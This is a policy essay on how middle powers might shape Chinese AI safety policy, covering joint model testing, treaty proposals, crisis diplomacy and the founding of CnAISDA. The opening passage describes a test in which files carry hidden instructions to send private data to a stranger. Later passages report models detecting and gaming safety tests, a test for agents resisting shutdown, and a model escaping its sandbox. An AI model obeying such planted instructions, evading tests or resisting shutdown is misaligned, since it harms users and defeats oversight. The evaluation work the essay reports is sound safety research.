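An exercise that Singapore and Britain led for a network of AI safety institutes gives some idea of how a joint test could work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists nine participants, and neither the United States nor China is among them. In the part that Singapore led, testers gave two models 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages, including Mandarin. In some tasks, a user asked the model to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A model passed if it did the work and ignored the instruction. Two other models graded the results, and human annotators checked them. The report calls the models A, B, C and D and emphasizes the method more than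 the scores.

Chinese experts have taken part in at least one of Singapore's exercises, a regional red-teaming challenge. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists China among the countries involved, along with India, Japan, South Korea and several members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This was a meeting of experts, a much weaker form of cooperation than two governments testing each other's models.

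Singapore could run the exercise again with one American and one Chinese model, and invite a testing institute from each country. It already has contacts on both sides. Koh reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026) that Anthropic has promised technical exchanges with Singapore's government on evaluating models. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab sent people to Singapore's May meeting.

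The American company would probably keep its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and let the testers use the model over the internet. The Chinese institute would see only what the model did, though this could still show an attacker where the safeguards fail. A Chinese company with an open-weight model would give away less, because the model is already public. If the company had held back its most capable version, as MiniMax did with M4, sharing that version would be a much bigger concession. The institutes would also show each other how they test, which is the information Bucknall and colleagues worry about.

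In return, each company would learn how its model copes with the other country's language and methods of attack. The results could be surprising. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in an earlier exercise, results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. The governments would learn what the other side counts as a failure. A Chinese tester might fail an answer about politics that an American tester thought harmless, and separating such disputes from disagreements about danger would be useful. Chinese regulators would also gain a working test that they could require at home.

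Several things could go wrong:

- **The models might recognise the test.** Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which outside testers could draw no reliable conclusion about the alignment of Anthropic's Claude 4.6, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Two well-behaved models could then give both governments false reassurance.
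- **A company might submit a safer version than the one it sells.** Singapore could repeat some tasks on the public version, but a model that only the company's own staff use would be out of reach.
- **The host might have too much control.** In the multilingual exercise, Singapore built the tools, ran the models and led the analysis. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and had no documented right to repeat the tests. Neither superpower would accept Kenya's position. France and South Korea ran their own variations of the later exercise, and a joint test could give each side the same right.
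- **The result might become a league table.** A headline that one country's model was more dangerous would probably end the cooperation, which is a good reason to keep the models anonymous.

Choosing the subject is harder. Bucknall and colleagues advise rivals to start with harmless topics, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. But Chinese rules already cover much of that, and the gap is in weapons and loss of control. Testing whether an agent resists shutdown might be a reasonable compromise, since it requires no secrets about pathogens or power grids. However, a model could easily pass by detecting that it was being tested.

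### If one side does not want a deal

The obvious objection to all this is that a broker has no power over a government that does not want an agreement. Whether that is decisive depends on why the government is unwilling. Let $B$ be what Beijing would gain if both countries kept a safety commitment, $L$ what it would lose if it kept the commitment while Washington secretly broke it, and $r$ the chance that Washington would keep it. Beijing gains by committing when

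$$rB > (1-r)L.$$

If $B$ is 10 and $L$ is 30, Beijing must be more than 75% sure that Washington will comply. If a trusted checker would catch a breach early enough to cut $L$ to 5, Beijing needs to be only about 33% sure, and Washington has less reason to cheat because it expects to be caught. A broker can therefore help with distrust, but it can do little if Beijing sees no gain in the commitment, because when $B$ is zero or less, even a perfect checker would not make committing worthwhile.

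The US and Chinese governments do seem to want some kind of deal. At their September 2026 talks on incident notification, they also agreed to keep discussing AI safety, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). But the talks are also evidence against the need for a broker, because the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier met at the headquarters of an American bank without a third country chairing.

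The superpowers might not want a middle power to verify compliance either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that Washington and Moscow monitored each other intensively under the START nuclear treaties, though it also mentions auditing by third parties. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. Better technology could shrink the broker's role further. Bengio and colleagues want research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing secrets. If both sides trusted such hardware, they would have less need for a broker such as Singapore, though somebody would still have to build and inspect the hardware.

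A third country could probably play a more modest role by preparing what a notification system needs. It could draft a definition of an incident and a common scale of severity, and host practice runs. Singapore seems to have such work in mind. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a minister there, named evaluation, incident reporting and communication as possible common ground.

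Singapore would also have to stay acceptable to both sides, which is getting harder. China has invited it to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads a rival coalition called Pax Silica. According to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), Singapore is weighing the Chinese invitation alongside its other international commitments, and ASEAN has no common position on either group.

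Shared science depends less on a deal than any other part of this approach. If Singapore published a good Mandarin-language test for agents that resist shutdown, Chinese regulators could adopt it whether or not Washington did anything similar.

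## The case that other countries cannot move Beijing

In January 2026 Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urged AI safety campaigners to stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies build AI. Campaigners in other countries had backed safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, looked for signatories to a treaty, and worked on ways to force concessions from the United States. He thinks that working through middle powers was never very effective and no longer works at all. Other sceptics can imagine an agreement, but think that only Washington and Beijing can make it, or that neither will sign until an AI disaster changes their minds.

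### Why Leicht thinks outside pressure fails

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. He concedes that its provisions on general-purpose models are better than the rest and that the code of practice is an effective way to implement them. But he expects the EU to give way whenever a rule becomes expensive for an American developer, because the developer can ask the US government to intervene. So far the EU has mostly gained some transparency, and he doubts this adds much to what California already requires. Diplomacy has done worse. Campaigners celebrated a call for AI red lines at the United Nations, but he suspects most people with real power over AI have never heard of it.

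He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with honesty because their coercive plan works out how much pressure it would take to stop a superpower. He accepts their answer but argues that if nothing milder would work, and no group of governments would agree to something so drastic, campaigners should give up on controlling development from abroad.

Leicht also expects foreign rules to work less well each time a government tries them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded partly because mid-level officials negotiated it before most politicians paid attention, and companies had adapted by the time opposition grew. Heads of government and voters now pay attention to AI, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies. He doubts a Democratic administration would welcome such rules either.

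He thinks that trying anyway does damage. American opponents can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style", and campaigners who announced that they would constrain the United States through foreign law have made treaties harder to get. Campaigners also lose influence at home when they ask a government to use its limited bargaining power for a global cause. Many were reluctant, for example, to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race.

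He would rather have the same people work on problems their own governments can solve. The EU cannot control how American companies build their models, so it needs better defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse them, which European rearmament money could fund. Middle powers also need an economic plan. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the government can tax the AI companies and redistribute the money, but a country that imports its AI may lose both the jobs and the tax revenue. Governments that feel cornered might start wars or cut off chip supplies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

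### How much of this applies to Beijing

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Washington. In his 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht describes himself as "not a China expert" and declines to discuss China's internal incentives. Each of his reasons therefore needs checking against what is known about Beijing.

Fear of retaliation probably matters less with China than with the United States. European governments depend on the United States for defence as well as for chips and models. China can punish a country through trade, but it has no security guarantee to withdraw. A European regulator may therefore find it easier to act against Alibaba than against Google. The argument about partisan backlash also applies less to China, since no opposition party there can win votes by calling a safety test European. Chinese officials could still reject a foreign demand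 as interference.

Leicht's point about political attention applies better, because Xi Jinping now speaks about keeping AI under human control. A foreign government could not get a major change adopted without the leadership noticing. But the standards committee TC260 revises its framework every year, and its members are the kind of mid-level experts Leicht considers easiest to influence.

One of Leicht's arguments addresses China directly. He argues that a treaty with real inspections would require giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, or at least to the institutions that oversee them, and that China would also have to accept scrutiny of its smuggled chips. He thinks both governments would find this politically intolerable. This is a good reason to doubt the prospects of an inspected treaty, but it gives little reason to doubt that China could adopt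 a better test for its own models, since Chinese regulators could run the test without showing anyone the results.

So the argument is strong against forcing Beijing but fairly weak against persuading it. The work Leicht recommends could even help persuade Beijing. In 2025 he complained that middle-power governments knew less about AI than the governments they hoped to constrain. A country that builds a good testing team to protect itself will know more, and may find faults that Chinese developers have missed. Britain's AI Security Institute was in that position when Kimi K3 escaped from its sandbox.

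His strategy would also make it harder for countries to act as brokers. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that middle powers should build data centres for American laboratories in exchange for guaranteed access to their models. For the most sensitive models, he expects Washington to set security standards that would "inevitably" cover a country's ties to China. A government that cut those ties to get the best American AI would have fewer contacts in Beijing.

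If Chinese regulators adopted a loss-of-control test from Singapore or London as part of their pre-launch assessment, Leicht's argument would fail for Beijing even if it held for Washington. China's binding rules do not appear to include such a test yet.

### What a position of strength would cost

Leicht sees one way middle powers might again affect AI development and serve as "a real third center of gravity", which is to first pursue their own interests and become strong. After the American government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, Leicht worked out in *The Moonshot* (2026) what this would take if strength meant owning a frontier laboratory.

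More than half of Leicht's $500 billion estimate is for computing, which would require about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips in data centres drawing five to six gigawatts. Staff would cost about $65 billion, and subsidies and payments to keep the support of voters and industries would cost another $80 billion. The likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they need American security guarantees. If everything went well, the laboratory might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch.

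Washington could also stop Nvidia from selling chips to the project. To protect it, members would threaten to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. A coalition that used its leverage to keep American chips flowing might have little left to influence Beijing.

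Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for a joint project, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. But even a successful joint project would have an uncertain effect on China. Beijing might listen to a third frontier power, or it might see another rival and speed up.

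### An agreement run by two countries

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI reflects another kind of scepticism about middle powers, since it gives the United States and China nearly all the authority over a worldwide halt to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore has to include both superpowers and then spread to everyone else. They expect the two to attract most other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions on some of the rest.

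An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would approve surprise inspections, set the budget, and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and checks how people use them. Each member could veto that body's decisions. The two could also amend the treaty by mutual agreement. Other countries could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

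The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, American and Chinese inspectors must be on site and approve the training in writing. An official from Beijing could therefore stop Mistral from training a medium-sized model in France, while the French government would have no such right over a model in Hangzhou.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement could work without the two countries, since they lead in AI, and that fewer members can change the rules faster when the technology changes. They compare the council to the Board of Governors in the nuclear inspection system, but that board has 35 member countries.

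Other governments would still help by finding and registering large clusters of AI chips on their territory, enforcing export controls against countries outside the agreement, and sharing intelligence about secret projects. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The council could also admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A coalition that owned a frontier laboratory would have that leverage, because the superpowers' halt could not last unless the coalition stopped too.

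The best reply is that a country can be essential to a deal without starting it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither superpower was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and they rely on leaders changing their minds once they understand the danger. Someone has to explain that danger to them, and in Beijing a Singaporean scientist might get a better hearing than an American official.

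The draft leaves little for a broker like the one Tran describes to do, but its notes mention an option that would give third countries real power. The superpowers could move important AI infrastructure abroad, where the host could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. If Beijing feared that Washington would sign, wait and then resume the race, American data centres in a neutral country would reassure it more than a signature would. Neither side is likely to accept this soon, because each would be handing over some of its most valuable strategic assets.

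The talks that Washington and Beijing began in September 2026 fit the two-power view so far. The view would be proved wrong if China accepted a binding limit on frontier AI that other countries had negotiated and the United States had not yet signed. A bilateral treaty that depended on a third country's inspectors or territory would be weaker evidence against it, because the superpowers would still have made the deal themselves.

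### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that even the two superpowers are unlikely to reach a serious agreement under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one. China cannot accept inspectors who need to see confidential weights and training processes. Middle powers worry more about getting access to AI than about regulating it, and regulators everywhere have far less money than AI companies. According to Chatham House, Britain launched its AI safety institute with £100 million for two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

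A disaster could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. It would focus public attention and let leaders override the officials and industries that normally block an agreement. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. But many crises lead to no such agreement, so Chatham House compares three of them.

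| Crisis | What helped or hindered cooperation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed in all major economies at once; experts understood the cause; central banks and the G20 already existed | New international banking rules and a stronger monitoring body |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Technical experts had authority in Britain; no international body had jurisdiction | Reforms in Britain, but very little international governance |
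| COVID-19 | Governments disputed the origin and blamed each other; the World Health Organization could not enforce anything | A pandemic agreement with important commitments missing or non-binding |

It draws four conditions for success from these cases: the harm falls on all major powers, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist, and others accept somebody's authority to act quickly.

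COVID-19 is the most worrying precedent for how China might respond to an AI disaster. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model shut down hospitals in Europe, and a British institute traced the attack to it. Beijing might treat the finding as an accusation and refuse to share its records, while Washington used the incident to justify tighter export controls. A failure that damaged Chinese and American banks in the same week would be more likely to produce rules, especially if experts from both countries investigated it together.

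The evidence for the four conditions is thin. It consists of three cases, none about AI, that the researchers chose because they differed in scale and response. These cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. The theory is also hard to disprove, because if an AI disaster led to no agreement, its supporters could say that the harm was too uneven or the institutions too weak. To test it, they would need to decide before the next crisis whether each condition holds.

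Middle powers would have useful work to do in the meantime. Chatham House wants governments to draft treaties in advance, set up private channels between officials, and prepare AI safety institutes to act as technical authorities in an emergency. It cites an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, whose text was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. Leicht also expects international AI rules to come out of crises, and wants narrow proposals that tired leaders could adopt at "a 2am top-level crisis meeting". He thinks traditional mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar need to learn more about AI first. The disaster would then have led Beijing to negotiate, but a country that had written the text could still claim some influence over what China signed.

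Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, reply that a world that waits for disaster before building serious institutions has already failed. Both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They propose an international agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments learn to regulate. Countries including Britain, Singapore, India and Japan could start it, and the United States and China could not delay it by staying away. Chatham House also wants institutions in place before a crisis, so the disagreement is about how much they could achieve before one happens. Chesterman and Hall make a good case that a coalition could set up the agency, but a weaker case that Beijing would change anything in response.

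Waiting for a crisis has a more serious problem if the danger is losing control of AI. Governments could write new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis because they were still in charge. Scher and colleagues want limits before anyone trains a dangerous system, since people might never regain control of a superintelligent one. A crisis would help only if it frightened both governments into acting and people survived it.

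The deadlock also concerns international agreements, and China can change its own rules without one. The crisis argument would fail if the United States and China signed a binding agreement with outside inspections in a year without a disaster, or if an AI accident met all four conditions and Beijing still refused to sign anything.

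## How Chinese AI safety policy is made and what foreign ideas have changed

China has written several AI rules without a treaty, and foreign ideas reached some of the people who drafted them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced how this happened. He picked out unusual terms and requirements in the finished regulations and looked for where each had first appeared in Chinese state media, scholarship or company reports. He also talked to advisers who had helped with the drafting.

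### The policy funnel

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world problems, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, a "world of ideas" where scholars and companies debate solutions, and the bureaucracy that writes the rule. Its follow-up, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), traces China's first major AI regulation, the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms, through each layer.

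The problem in that case was Toutiao, a ByteDance app that used an algorithm to choose news stories for each reader. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. Some complaints about it, such as those over vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements, would have been familiar in any country.

Party ideology turned these complaints into a political matter. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. Since 1949 the Party has largely decided which news the Chinese public sees, and it could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao had let an algorithm choose which stories to feature. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal the same month, and in April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration made app stores block downloads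 of Toutiao for three weeks.

Xi seems to have had little to do with the details of AI regulation. As of 2023, Sheehan had found no sign that Xi had directed any of the rules. In 2018 Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, which gave officials a goal but left them to work out how to meet it. Nobody would propose a rule that contradicted his stated wishes, but officials had a lot of freedom within those limits, partly because AI regulation was technical and new, and ministries had not yet spent decades defending their positions on it. They could lose some of that freedom as the leadership pays more attention to AI.

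In the world of ideas, people who are not officials can change what a rule covers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery workers who ran red lights because an algorithm had set impossible delivery times, and it went viral. Within a year the draft regulation on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers, and advisers told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Companies can also influence rules, as Tencent's research institute did when it objected to the word "deepfake" in a 2020 report and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. Two years later the term was in the title of a regulation. Tencent may have regretted proposing it, because officials also adopted the term's much broader definition, which covered AI-generated text as well as face-swapping.

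Officials began working on the rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes well before a draft was published. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked an industry alliance to study both subjects. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, led the work, and the group drafted company pledges and technical requirements. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put both subjects on its legal agenda for the next five years. A bureau of the Cyberspace Administration then wrote the text. Officials may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, and they ask some of them to draft passages. The draft goes to the agency's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public for comment, and back to the ministries before the final version is published. Each ministry can add its own concerns. The market regulator, which signed the final version of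 the algorithm rules, was probably responsible for a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition.

Proposals often go back and forth between these layers, so the process is less orderly than the funnel suggests. Foreigners have no say over Party ideology and no role in the ministries, but they might have some effect through the Chinese scholars, journalists and company researchers who advise the drafters, because they can influence what those people read.

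### Where foreign ideas enter

Some foreign influence comes from events rather than ideas. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after China finished its regulation on deep synthesis, and Chinese officials soon decided they needed another regulation. The American scandal over Character.ai also contributed later to China's rules on AI companions.

Foreign research also shapes how Chinese writers describe a problem. In February 2019, an internet user put one actress's face on another's in a television clip, and the Chinese press had to explain deepfakes to its readers. Sheehan found that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. One reported on a US military project to detect fake videos, and another cited a video by the Carnegie Endowment.

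The best-documented case of a foreign model entering a Chinese regulation is the algorithm registry, where companies must register certain algorithms with the government. When the Cyberspace Administration consulted experts on the algorithm rules, one pointed to New York City's recently published directory of the algorithms its agencies used. Both systems publish basic descriptions of what an algorithm is for and how it works, and sometimes of the data behind it. But New York's directory helps citizens monitor their government, while China's registry covers private companies and gives the state much more information than it gives the public.

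Sheehan calls New York only a possible inspiration for the algorithm registry, and Chinese sources are at least as plausible. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for such a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The Chinese state also registers things such as construction projects and the colour of cars, and the Cyberspace Administration had created a registry for blockchain services in 2019. So China might well have created an algorithm registry without New York's example. The example may have made an existing proposal easier to defend, or helped officials decide what to publish.

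The idea of a registry entered Chinese policy as a modest transparency measure, and at first companies only had to file some information. After chatbots became popular in 2023, officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. This made the registry close to a licence, and it became the main check on Chinese models before release. In October 2023 a standards body published draft tests for models seeking registration, which required, for example, that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive questions be acceptable.

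None of these examples comes from a middle power. The European Union might have provided one, because Chinese policy analysts hoped to learn from the debate on the EU's AI Act before writing their own rules, but the EU was slow and they went ahead without it. A foreign government that wants Chinese drafters to borrow its work probably has to finish that work before they write their rules.

### How Chinese scientists built CnAISDA

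Middle powers played a clearer part in creating CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs CnAISDA's history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It credits a small group of policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea inside a political system until officials adopt it.

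A few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory committee to the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. Its chair was Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Most officials were still more concerned about politically sensitive content. By 2023, after the COVID-19 lockdowns, they were also anxious to revive the economy, and the final version of that year's generative AI rules was less strict on companies than the draft. Chinese researchers were also producing more work on extreme risks. SALAD-Bench, for example, includes tests of whether a language model would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

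Foreign colleagues gave these scientists a larger audience. In May 2023 Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October several prominent Chinese scientists met Western counterparts in Oxford and called for coordinated action on AI safety.

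The following month Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government made frontier AI its main subject and, controversially, invited China. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the EU, Britain and 25 other countries, and so accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Britain also asked the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. Three Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, advised on the report, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers.

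The new institutes gave Chinese scientists something specific to ask for. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July the Party leadership included an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in its plans for the next five years. It did not specify which risks the system should cover, and the official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy. But a senior official in Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, linked the plan to controlling general-purpose models.

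Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the institute. At the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement.

CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founding document called for scientific agreement on red lines, early-warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence, and a global ability to limit the spread of dangerous models. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA to foreigners as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. She still disagreed with some Western views. In a *South China Morning Post* article, she disputed Bengio's position on the dangers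 of open-source models, arguing that although people could misuse them more easily, their openness made problems easier to find.

The other leading figures also knew both officials and foreign scientists well, so officials could hear warnings about AI from people they already trusted. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had "suddenly found a way to create a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing. He and Xue co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management (2024) published a full Chinese translation.

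CnAISDA is a network that links Tsinghua with research centres that already worked on AI, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This meant the government did not have to choose among the rival groups. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another industry-ministry body, is a surprising member because it has little background in AI. It may be there to represent economic development interests. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association's listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website existed only in English.

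Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter mainly by giving its members more standing, and the members' later work fits that. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke in April 2026 on a panel about existential risk hosted by the US senator Bernie Sanders, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). In China, CAICT published a report on AI safety governance in its own name in January 2026, arguing that methods for defending and testing AI are still immature and that companies urgently need a systematic framework to follow.

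### How much of this was Britain's doing

The timing fairly strongly supports the case for British influence, because nobody in the Chinese group could have asked for a counterpart to foreign safety institutes before any existed. Britain founded one of the first two institutes, chose the subject of the Bletchley summit and invited China. CnAISDA's founding document describes the work of such institutes as evaluation, research and standard-setting, which is close to how Britain had described its own institute's work. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's international origins to Bletchley.

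But the United States announced its institute at the same summit, and an American non-profit had brought Chinese and Western scientists together on extinction risk six months earlier. The Chinese scientists had been concerned for years, and some of them would probably have sought a national body eventually. Beijing was also already seeking a bigger role, and had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before Bletchley. The interviews may add to the difficulty, because people who helped to build an organisation have some reason to stress their own part in it.

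Rivalry between Chinese institutions explains the network structure well enough without a foreign model. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, but the dates make it doubtful that the structure is another import. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, four months after Zeng Yi showed his slide about a Chinese "research network".

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. This fits with Sheehan's earlier finding that Chinese officials regarded global leadership on AI rules as a "nice-to-have", well behind political control, social problems and economic growth. A goal that low on the list can justify an association with no visible budget that sends respected professors to conferences, but it gives the government little reason to make Alibaba delay a model.

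So Britain's Bletchley summit probably led China to create a new safety body, CnAISDA, sooner than it otherwise would have, and influenced the body's purpose. This is one of the best documented cases of a middle power influencing Chinese AI safety policy, but the influence was limited because at its launch CnAISDA was not set up to test models domestically and had no power over the companies that make them.

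Company safety commitments are a parallel case. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks setting limits on acceptable risk. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed then, and two more joined in Paris. Seventeen signed the domestic commitments of December 2024. Singer and colleagues see this as a foreign idea that spread better once a Chinese organisation had adopted it. They advise foreigners to focus less on formal agreements and more on shared technical concerns that China can build into its own rules. The drawback is that the Chinese version is also voluntary, and foreigners have even less standing to complain when a company ignores it.

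### What Chinese readers make of Western warnings

Chinese non-experts also read Western writing on AI safety. AI Frontiers examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and discussions about four American works: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and others, "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All four predict that AI will far exceed human ability within a few years.

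The coverage was mostly serious. About 85% of the sources explained the work they discussed without taking a position on it. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, but "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each probably reached more than a million readers in total. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, one user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels were already over a cliff.

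Editors often removed political content. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four works. Among sources on Amodei's essay, which describes the Communist Party as a threat, only 18% mentioned it. A prominent financial news provider translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph on the Party. AI Frontiers attributes the omissions to cautious editors rather than state orders, because the originals are freely available in China and some sources discussed the sensitive passages. As a result, warnings about loss of control reach Chinese readers more easily than arguments for beating China.

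This evidence shows what people read, but little about officials. The only state-linked coverage came from a state media outlet that picked up two of the works and a state-backed think tank that discussed a third. A neutral summary also doesn't show whether anyone found the argument convincing. All four works are American, so any effect they have on Chinese opinion doesn't come from a middle power.

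Chinese state media use foreign warnings when they suit the state's message. In July 2026, shortly before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Xinhua article illustrated the risks of AI with Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in common software and devise attacks on them. It also quoted Hinton and a new UN scientific panel. The article then used these dangers to argue for the kind of global governance China supports, and praised Chinese open-source models for making AI cheaper in developing countries. In September, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic researchers' warnings about human extinction had drawn attention in China as well.

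Chinese experts also reject some foreign ideas. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025). They argue that the two technologies work differently, and that a Cold War picture of two superpowers may leave out other countries. Middle powers that want a role in AI governance could find the second argument useful in Beijing.

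People in Chinese AI companies may be less worried. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that they increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet take superintelligence seriously (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". People who see self-improvement as an ordinary engineering goal have less reason to ask for a test of it.

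### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about AI that went further than most official texts. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), signed Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November.

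According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the second layer of the funnel, where the Party decides what counts as a problem, so a scholar proposing a rule on loss of control can now cite a Party journal instead of an American essay.

There are reasons to be cautious about the essay. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress in AI. The warning is one sentence long and follows passages on deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

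The remedies in the essay are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines but also reasonable room for companies to experiment, and does not call for slowing AI down. The proposed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response repeat what the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, had called for in April 2025. Singer and colleagues thought CnAISDA's experts might have influenced the Politburo, since the association had asked for early warnings two months before. That is possible, but officials could have taken the same phrases from their plans for floods or epidemics.

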